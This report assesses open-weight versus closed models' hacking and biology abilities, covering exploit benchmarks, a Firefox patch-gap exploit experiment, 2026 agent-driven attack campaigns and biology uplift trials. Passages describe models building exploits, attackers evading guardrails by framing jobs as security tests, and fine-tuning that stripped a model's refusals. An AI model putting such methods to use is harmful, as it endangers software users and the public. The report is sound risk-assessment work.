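K3 was much worse at building exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench and didn't reach the final stage, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, in any of the 41 cases. The most capable models reached that stage in an average of 20 cases. So a model can work its way through a network that AISI built to be vulnerable and still be unable to write an advanced browser exploit.

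The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation from stronger models as a possible reason for this pattern. That would make some sense, because the leading companies try to stop their public models from helping with advanced attacks, so anyone copying those models' answers would presumably collect few good examples of exploits.

### GLM-5.3 comes close on exploits

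In July, Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at generating exploits. Semgrep had just found that GLM-5.2 was slightly better than Anthropic's coding agent at detecting one common type of flaw, for about $0.17 per flaw, but Dennison considered detection less important than generating exploits. He seems to have been right about the open-weight models available then, but Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the following month.

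In its release notes, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai describes the model's hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise hacking tasks. Both accounts can be true if the practice worked better than Z.ai planned. Z.ai made this progress in two months without a new base model, so another developer might be able to do the same.

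Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. That is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although the two testers ran the benchmark with different software. The gain was much smaller on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, where GLM-5.2 scored 77.2% and GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%. Every other model in Z.ai's comparison scored between those two. Anyone who looked only at CyberGym would have thought that open models had caught up before GLM-5.3.

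During the two weeks that Z.ai held back the weights, it gave access to selected security partners. This was a much shorter version of what Anthropic had done with Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's totals of 50 successes for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview also come from ExploitBench, with the equivalent of ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws. Chance could easily explain a difference of six even if all the attempts were independent, and the uncertainty is greater than that because a model that fails on a flaw once will probably fail on it again. The result is good evidence that the models are similar on this test, but it doesn't show which is better.

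Anthropic also has its own benchmark, in which a model has to take full control of how a program runs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on four of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on six, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Kimi K3 and a smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, failed every task. Kumari reported that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did too.

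Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and it combined them into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, had predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would probably increase. Many users are slow to install patches, so a cheap model that can exploit a flaw soon after it is announced would make such attacks easier.

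GLM-5.3 was further behind on longer attacks. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 scenarios with several dependent stages, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, The Straits Times reported, though the tests were not identical. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws in open-source code, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the firm examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The model might do worse on private software, which it is less likely to have seen in training.

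### What the testers stand to gain

Most of these testers have a stake in the results. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, keeps its own weights private and wants more regulation. Evidence that an open competitor is dangerous helps Anthropic's case, although showing that a free model nearly equals one it thought too dangerous to sell doesn't help its sales. Z.ai benefits from high scores. Semgrep and Irregular work in security, and demand for their services probably grows when companies worry about hacking.

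CAISI sells no product, but it tests Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reported that the US Commerce Secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" after CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. American officials might welcome findings both that Chinese models are unsafe and that they are well behind American ones. AISI has less obvious reasons to favour either finding, though part of its purpose is to warn defenders.

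The testers don't all have the same interests, so their broad agreement about GLM-5.3 matters. Z.ai and Anthropic both found it far better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits. In its 17 September assessment, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

### Why the lags differ

The AI safety firm Lyptus Research estimated how long human experts would need for the tasks that AI models succeed at half the time. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months on this measure, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

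| Tester | Open-weight model | What the test measured | Closed model used for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Several, January to September 2025 | Hacking | Leading models | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research | Several | 291 hacking tasks | Closed models in general | 5.7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | A long attack | Sonnet 4.5, which did better | More than 7 months |
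| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | A long attack | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several tests combined | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Leading American systems | About 4 months |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | Browser exploits | Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |

Some of the variation comes from task length. Both models that AISI tested in July had a longer lag on long attacks than on short tasks, as one would expect if small differences in reliability build up. Two models that get each step right 99% and 95% of the time would look almost equally good on a single step, but the first would complete 32 steps about 72% of the time and the second only 19%.

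Limits on tokens and time also affect test results. Lyptus found that with two million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. With ten million, it could handle tasks that take 10.5 hours. A tight limit can therefore greatly understate what a model can do, and may understate some models more than others.

Time limits can also favour fast models. In one of Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 built 105 exploits in two hours, almost three times as many as Kimi K3, which built 36. But Z.ai assumed that GLM-5.3 writes 115 tokens a second and K3 only 40, so K3 needs about six hours to write what GLM-5.3 writes in two. Given six hours, K3 built 70, so with roughly equal amounts of text, GLM-5.3 built 1.5 times as many exploits. GLM-5.3's extra speed would matter less to an attacker with a few days to spare than to one in a hurry.

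Testers can also underestimate open models by running them badly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of general ability, warns that outside hosting companies may degrade a model's performance, which exaggerates the lag. CAISI avoided this with GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. The same analysis found a larger error in the opposite direction, with public benchmarks understating the lag by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If the same is true of hacking benchmarks, ExploitBench, which is public, would make GLM-5.3 look closer to Mythos Preview than it is. Irregular's finding about memorised code supports this concern, but Anthropic's own benchmark also put the two models fairly close together.

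The measured lag also depends on the comparison model. CAISI could describe GLM-5.2 as four months behind because Opus 4.6 closely matched it. When no closed model is a close match, the lag depends on how the tester interpolates between releases. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have been an average of four months behind on its overall index since January 2026. But a model's overall lag can differ from its lag at hacking, as GLM-5.2's did in CAISI's tests.

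A lag in months also says little about how different two models are unless one knows how fast the leaders are improving. If the length of task that the leaders can complete doubles every D months, a model that is L months behind can complete tasks that are

2^(−L/D)

times as long as theirs. AISI estimated in February that D was 4.7 months for hacking. At that rate, a model four months behind could handle tasks 55% as long as the leaders could, and a model seven months behind could handle tasks 36% as long. AISI's estimate in November had been eight months, which would make the same two figures 71% and 55%. Since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted, an open model four months behind them could be further away in ability than these figures suggest.

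### Open models reach April's level as the leaders move on

GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios, which suggests that the leading models are again well ahead on long attacks. They are also ahead on exploits. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in the summer, had overtaken Mythos Preview on ExploitBench before GLM-5.3 came out. In Z.ai's own comparison, the two best American models scored 78.0% and 76.5%, while GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%.

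A test by the evaluation company Vals AI found a much smaller difference. In one simulation, attackers could enter a company's network through its public website. In the other, they had to break into one company to reach another. An open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, compared with 81% for OpenAI's most advanced hacking model, which only trusted partners may use. These figures come from a Russian-language news report by The Geek, *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.

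The eight-point difference can't be converted into a gap in months without knowing how fast scores on the test have been rising. It might also be small because many of the tasks are easy for both models. An attack cost $2 to $3 in tokens with DeepSeek, compared with $17 to $46 with GPT-6-Sol, another OpenAI model. Ryan Krishnan, who heads Vals AI, thinks this gives defenders a strong reason to use open models and may make restrictions on closed ones less effective than their developers hoped.

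The most capable hacking models are still closed, which offers some reassurance if danger is judged by a model's rank. If it is judged by an absolute threshold, whether open models are dangerous depends on where that threshold is set. If Opus 4.6 was already dangerous, anyone could download an equally dangerous model by June. If the threshold is Mythos Preview's ability to build browser exploits, GLM-5.3 had roughly reached it by the end of August. The evidence is less clear for long attacks on networks, since K3 completed The Last Ones only once in ten attempts, while Mythos Preview completed it six times. If nothing below GPT-6 Astra is dangerous enough, open models have probably not reached the threshold yet.

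A commentator in Lawfare wants governments to prepare for everyone having a model as capable as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on their desktop computer. Open models do not yet make this possible. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes even at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. For now, someone who wants to run it privately has to buy or rent a set of expensive servers.

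## What happened after GLM-5.3 was released

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August 2026. Until then, every model that built browser exploits about as well as Mythos Preview had stayed under its developer's control. The following three months are the closest thing to a test of the four positions, because anyone could now download a model with an ability that Anthropic had withheld. However, the effects of the release are hard to isolate because other models improved over the same months and attackers also got better software for running them.

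### Turning a repair into an attack

The best evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do to real software comes from Epoch AI. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the *patch gap*, the time between a developer publishing a fix and users receiving it. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so anyone can read a fix before it reaches users. Mozilla describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, but someone who recognises one can work out which flaw it closes and attack people who don't have it yet.

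The researchers gave the model each Firefox version, a few simple tools and everything public by the release date, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the released version. It then worked without further help, deciding which changes mattered for security and how to use them. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

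GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. The computation cost about $1,000 per version. No company hosting the model blocked the work, though the researchers had presented it as a security exercise. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computation. Ament and colleagues don't treat those failures as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

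Anthropic had run a comparable test on Mythos Preview, which built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. GLM-5.3 succeeded on all six versions it attacked, but it could choose among all the fixes waiting for each release and needed only one successful attack per version. The success rates therefore don't show which model is stronger, but a downloadable model could do much of what had worried Anthropic about Mythos Preview.

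The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic offline test environment, and a criminal would have to pay for some of that too. Firefox now ships updates every week, so after the initial preparation, a new exploit for every release would cost about $52,000 a year if the method kept working.

This kind of attack may not keep working, because the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. They expect the fix to make similar attacks harder in future. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders.

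The experiment also left out the later stages of a real attack, such as bringing people to the page before the next update and using stolen files to make money or gain further access. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic similarly said Mythos Preview's attacks on Windows would need "further work" to become a real campaign. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would also need access to something far more important than an ordinary user's files. Epoch's researchers are more worried about routers and phones, whose updates can take weeks or months to arrive.

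### What became public in "Black October"

Between 16 and 23 October, so many serious flaws and break-ins became public that some security specialists began calling the month "Black October". The most alarming were a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. Sundararajan's *Black October* explains that the flaws, soon named PHP2Shell, could let an outsider take control of a web server, and that two groups of defenders had found them. The AI firm Calif used OpenAI's frontier models, and Google's security company Wiz used its own. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody had made it work.

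Details leaked before the repairs were ready on 21 October. The US National Security Agency urged website owners to install the repairs immediately or go offline until they could, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*. Many sites, including some government ones, shut down temporarily as a precaution. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, recorded millions of attempted attacks.

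Far fewer attacks are known to have succeeded. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* followed up the main disclosures:

| Software or company | Known attacks | Confirmed damage by early November |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | Widespread attempts, the first on 17 October | Attackers took over 24 firewalls and a management server |
| Node.js and other software using Google's Brotli decoder | Some, according to US officials | Few public details |
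| Plex media servers | Active from 17 October | Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners, on an unknown number of servers |
| GitLab | Attempts on an earlier flaw, none reported on the newest | None established |
| eMudhra, which issues website certificates | None reported | None established |

Two of the captured firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' servers but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Wiz had not seen a complete, successful PHP2Shell attack in its own data.

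Attempts outnumbered successes partly because an exploit built for one PHP server rarely works on another, since each server arranges its memory differently. A flaw shared by most of the web could have caused the kind of simultaneous failure that worries people who focus on wide deployment, but the differences between servers gave some protection.

"Black October" included new discoveries made with AI, but some of its events had little to do with AI. At least one was a human mistake. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that eMudhra had generated its secret keys so badly that one of them was the number 4. Plex had fixed its flaws in early August, but some people hadn't installed the fix, and attackers exploited the flaws a day after a researcher published an explanation in October.

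### Disclosures rose, and so did attacks

The rise in disclosures began before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Google's analysts found that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). They also found that *zero-day* exploits, which use flaws that have no fix yet, averaged 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026 before rising to 22 in August, as NTN24 reported in *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*.

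Microsoft fixed nearly 1,000 flaws in September, about ten times its usual monthly number, and more than 1,400 in October. It gave most of the credit to AI bug-hunting, and the Center for AI Safety says Anthropic's Claude apparently helped find many of the October flaws. Fixing an old flaw makes software safer once people install the fix. Attackers were already exploiting only one of the October flaws when Microsoft released the fixes. By then, the company had disclosed more than 4,000 flaws, and US officials had added 26 Microsoft flaws to their 2026 list of those known to be exploited.

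Counts of attacks also rose, though they are less reliable. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that Wiz had linked nine incidents to AI agents by the end of October, and that companies disclosed another twenty in the next three weeks. Requests for Wiz's emergency help tripled. Wiz sells protection against such attacks, and investigators will find more AI agents once they have learned to recognise them. But more careful labelling alone would not triple requests for help. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the FBI all published similar warnings in October or November.

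Much of the activity used ARTEX, a free scaffold that connects a model to hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several agents. Its developer released it in July for security testing. Attackers had adopted it by August, according to an FBI alert described in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The attackers belong to many unrelated groups.

In South Korea, attackers took personal information about some 67,000 people from financial institutions. The FBI said that a break-in at the backup supplier ConnectWise gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. Microsoft, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*, said that the group *attempted* to sign in to that many. Microsoft added that most of the group's targeting failed, although it gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations.

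Another group targeted more than 200 organisations in under two weeks, and the security firm CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside nine of them, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. A single hacker had more success with a different scaffold, Cairn. The hacker's agents tried more than 1,200 websites and broke into those of over 100 companies for about $5,000 in total, according to NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*. One victim, the agricultural machinery maker Deere, said it had no indication that the hacker had reached sensitive information.

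More prominent victims followed in November. The European Commission had to shut down two staff applications, and three American intelligence agencies, including the CIA, had data stolen by attackers who "apparently" used ARTEX, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* it. Outsiders may not learn for years how much damage the thefts did. Still, none of the confirmed harm from these attacks comes close to mass deaths or the collapse of critical systems.

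### Which models the attackers chose

The FBI's alert gives the broadest evidence. Chinese models were the most common in the attackers' ARTEX installations it describes, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. They were capable enough and cheap, and they had no "observable guardrails" if the user described the job as a security test. The alert mentions GLM only as one of the models ARTEX can use.

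Individual cases mostly fit this pattern. The group that CrowdStrike followed relied mainly on DeepSeek and also used a second commercial model that the firm couldn't identify. The hacker who broke into over 100 companies appears to have combined DeepSeek with Anthropic's Claude Code. Google's analysts found a more advanced system, with comments in Russian, on an exposed server. It studied new patches, wrote exploits and launched them without human help, using several models, including frontier ones and others that ran locally. Its method resembles the one in Epoch's experiment, but the analysts saw it attack web applications, not browsers.

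Investigators have not publicly tied any of these attacks to GLM-5.3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the Flash models, had failed every task on Anthropic's exploit benchmark, so attackers who used it probably worked without the ability that made GLM-5.3 alarming. Most attackers didn't need that ability, because stolen passwords and unpatched flaws were enough. Microsoft found that ARTEX introduced no new attack techniques, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, likewise said that most attackers were still going after known problems, only faster and on a larger scale.

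Cost may explain the choice. The Cairn hacker spent about $50 on each successful break-in, so paying $1,000 for a browser exploit that stops working within days would have made little sense. Such exploits could become worthwhile as defenders close the easier routes, or for an attacker who can bring thousands of people to one malicious page, making the cost per victim tiny.

Even where an attacker used DeepSeek, the attack may not have depended on the model's weights being public, because people can also use open-weight models through hosted services. In the largest campaign that Amazon uncovered, agents stole access keys for hosted models and used them to pay for the search for more keys, as Cybernews reported in *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. A hosting company could cut off such use but could not stop someone from running a private copy, so open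 weights may matter more once hosts tighten their checks.

The evidence also over-represents careless attackers, because researchers learned much of what they know from mistakes such as leaving control panels exposed to the internet. They counted more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX panels in early November. A disciplined group that ran GLM-5.3 on its own servers would be far harder to observe.

Closed models still had a clear advantage for some attacks. Hacktron asked several models to adapt the PHP2Shell exploit to a new target. The frontier models did it within hours, but none of the open models succeeded.

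Cheap open-weight models therefore probably contributed to the rise in attacks, but the evidence doesn't show that they caused it. The spread of ARTEX explains the timing at least as well as GLM-5.3 does. ARTEX's developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but by late November researchers had found more than 130 variants.

### What three months can settle

In April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote more cautiously that if such abilities spread, the consequences "could be severe". Lambert quotes both as examples of exaggeration. If Wiblin meant a disaster within weeks, events since August are evidence against his claim, but only indirect evidence, because defenders had a head start on GLM-5.3. Anthropic's warning is harder to refute because it gave no timeframe.

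Lambert's own prediction of an acceleration without a step change has held up better. However, the Korean financial institutions, the European Commission and the intelligence agencies don't fit his view that the worst effects had reached only companies running large digital products. McCarthy and Ramati also point to reports of overwhelming demand for incident response across the industry. Such strain could turn an acceleration into a step change.

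Three months without a catastrophe, like an older model's clean record, provide very little evidence about rare events. If GLM-5.3 created a 20% chance of catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 95% chance of getting through three months without one. If the yearly chance were 2%, the figure would be 99.5%. The record is stronger evidence against a prediction that a catastrophe was 90% likely within three months, because that prediction implied only a 10% chance of this outcome.

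Slow adoption may also explain why there have been no worse attacks. Attackers started using ARTEX within weeks of its release, so they can move quickly when a tool makes familiar work easier, but an attack on a power grid or water supply would take longer to prepare.

Each of the four positions has gained some support. Defenders using the best closed models found the PHP flaws before any known attack, the kind of early warning that people who focus on the frontier hope for. Advocates of absolute thresholds were right that a withheld ability would soon be cheap to use, though a catastrophic threshold may be higher than Mythos Preview's level. The attackers' preference for DeepSeek's Flash models fits the view that widely used, mid-level systems can do a lot of harm, though not yet catastrophic harm. As for defences, the number of exposed machines vulnerable to PHP2Shell fell by about 67%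 in a week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one vulnerable machine.

Both models and scaffolds are improving, which is the strongest reason not to extrapolate from these months. Present attacks are noisy and leave recognisable traces, which helps defenders catch them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report and expects them to become stealthier. Moonshot AI was due to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and Epoch's researchers thought that model might be better than GLM-5.3 at exploiting the patch gap.

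## What tests of open-weight and older models show about biological risk

Testers can find out whether a model can break into a company's network by building a network and letting the model try, but nobody can responsibly run the same kind of test for a pandemic. Researchers who study biological risk from general-purpose language models therefore rely on exam questions, written plans and harmless laboratory work, and have to infer what the results would mean for a real attack.

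### From exam questions to laboratory work

These tests differ in how closely they resemble what an attacker would have to do. Knowledge questions are the least realistic, followed by troubleshooting questions, which ask why an experiment went wrong, and then planning tasks, such as writing a *protocol*, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. The most realistic tests are trials in which people do practical work in a laboratory, some with a model's help and some without. The more realistic tests are slower and more expensive to run.

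Models surpassed human experts on more basic biology tests some time ago. The UK AI Security Institute tested models released up to October 2025 on open-ended biology questions. Experts scored 38%, and the best models scored up to 60% higher, which implies a score of about 61%. On troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44%, and the best models scored almost 90% higher.

A high score on one kind of test is only weak evidence that a model will succeed at the next, more demanding kind of task. Some knowledge tests partly measure skill at taking tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats, scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Troubleshooting questions present a clearly described problem, whereas a person planning an experiment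 has to work out what matters and get every step right. The institute found that models could retrieve the pieces for a DNA design task but struggled to put them together in the right order. Even a correct plan needs someone with the practical skill to carry it out and notice when it is failing.

Novices also don't get the best possible results from models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours to solve difficult biology problems on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them. The samples were small, with 10 people from non-technical backgrounds and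 47 from technical ones.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar effect in planning. Non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virus experiment, compared with people using only the internet. That increase in odds would raise a 10% success rate to 34%, or a 50% rate to 82%, so the effect on success rates is smaller than the odds can make it sound.

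### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advantage carries over to practical work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

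Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence but did not use a dangerous virus. Staff told them what to achieve but not how to do it. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

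The near-identical results are weaker evidence than they look, because the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The researchers later pooled the results from all five tasks in the trial and estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Models might therefore slightly hinder novices or more than double their success rate, but a tenfold improvement looks very unlikely. The group with models also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group.

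Even a modest advantage could matter if it applied at every stage of an attack. The group described earlier had a 20% chance of success at each of five independent stages. If a model made success 1.42 times as likely at each stage, the group's overall chance would rise from about one in 3,000 to one in 540. It would be one in 25 at the top of the estimate's interval and one in 14,000 at the bottom. The trial doesn't show that the advantage multiplies in this way. Its estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, slightly lower than the estimate for one typical task and just as uncertain.

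Participants' experiences suggest why models that scored well on tests helped them so little. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and novices may not have known enough to spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video conveys manual skills better. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But the UK AI Security Institute reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed, so it is unclear how much practice with models would help.

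The tasks in the trial were probably easier than a real attack. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and tested the stages separately. But the trial may have understated how much models can help an attacker. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and a trained biologist might ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Newer models may also give better help, and the researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

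The trial's age is partly an advantage for assessing older models, though. Its newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out that August, so the trial now provides direct evidence of what models more than a year old can do for a novice.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

An attacker with an open-weight model can also train it further. OpenAI studied this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, using a method that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call *malicious fine-tuning* in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to almost zero without damaging its general ability. They also trained it on specialist biology material and trained it to use a web browser better. They assumed an attacker with expertise and at least a million dollars to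 spend on computation, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had rated below "High" for biology. A model rated "High" gives novices meaningful help. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3.

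Among open-weight models, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable, though often by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, it scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High". Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities already available, but did not expect a significant advance.

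The study was more demanding than the usual test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because attackers can remove refusals. But Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, which people could already download, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. This makes the release of gpt-oss look more consequential than it was.

The comparison with o3 also depends on OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below "High", and the company had an interest in releasing gpt-oss. It was already treating its ChatGPT Agent system as "High" in biology, so o3 did not represent the most capable systems of the time. None of the tests involved laboratory work.

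The conclusion is also more than a year old. OpenAI treats its later model GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology, and open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 have improved too. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might eventually reach "High", possibly through the kind of "risk creep" that worries the Frontier Model Forum.

### What newer open-weight models will answer

GLM-5.2 is close to the leading closed models on some general science questions. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. The gap was wider on science olympiad problems, where GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview 83.0%. Neither test focuses on dangerous biology, so the results show only that GLM-5.2 has much of the general scientific ability that an attacker might want.

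CAISI also tested how GLM-5.2 responds to sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but wrong answer would have counted as a safeguard failure. The results show how much an ordinary user could get by asking, but not what a determined attacker could get after removing the model's refusals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may also be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

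Concordia AI, which runs a monitoring platform in China, compared a wider range of models from 15 developers. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest score on its biological risk index had risen 38% in a year. Open and closed models were broadly similar in capability and safety, except in biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower. Only 15% of models refused more than four-fifths of one set of hazardous biology questions, and 35% refused fewer than one-fifth.

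Concordia's index appears to account for safeguards as well as ability, because the GPT and Claude models score low on risk despite being among the most capable. That makes sense for models that people use through a company's service. But for an open-weight model whose safeguards an attacker has removed, a good refusal score provides little protection, and the model's ability matters much more.

### What developers conclude about their own models

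Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make known weapons. CB-2 covers help for experts and the development of novel weapons. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on which biological questions models should refuse, reports that Anthropic protects Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly give the help described in CB-1. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

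Such ratings are partly precautionary, so they don't necessarily conflict with the laboratory trial, in which models made so little difference. In 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because, as O'Brien and colleagues quote it, the company "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education. Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, and the results did not rule out such help either, since the estimate for a typical task allowed for up to a 2.6-fold improvement.

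The precaution is harder to apply to an open-weight model. If a downloadable model became as capable in biology as Opus 4, then by Anthropic's reasoning it would need protections that its developer could not enforce after release. The developer would have to decide beforehand whether to publish the weights. There is little agreement on how to decide this, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

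### Releasing a model without the dangerous knowledge

Developers could also publish the weights of a model that never learned the most worrying material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used keywords to flag documents that might contain knowledge related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a second program to check some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

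The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two versions of the WMDP-Bio questions, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted learning the missing material during 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which can weaken such safeguards by accident, did not bring back the missing knowledge.

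The filtered models could still find an answer in a passage that O'Brien and colleagues gave them, so an attacker might make up for the missing knowledge with a search tool. The researchers point out that someone who can find the information that way could also read it without a model's help, which limits how much the model adds. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, stopped the models from using supplied passages. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant text.

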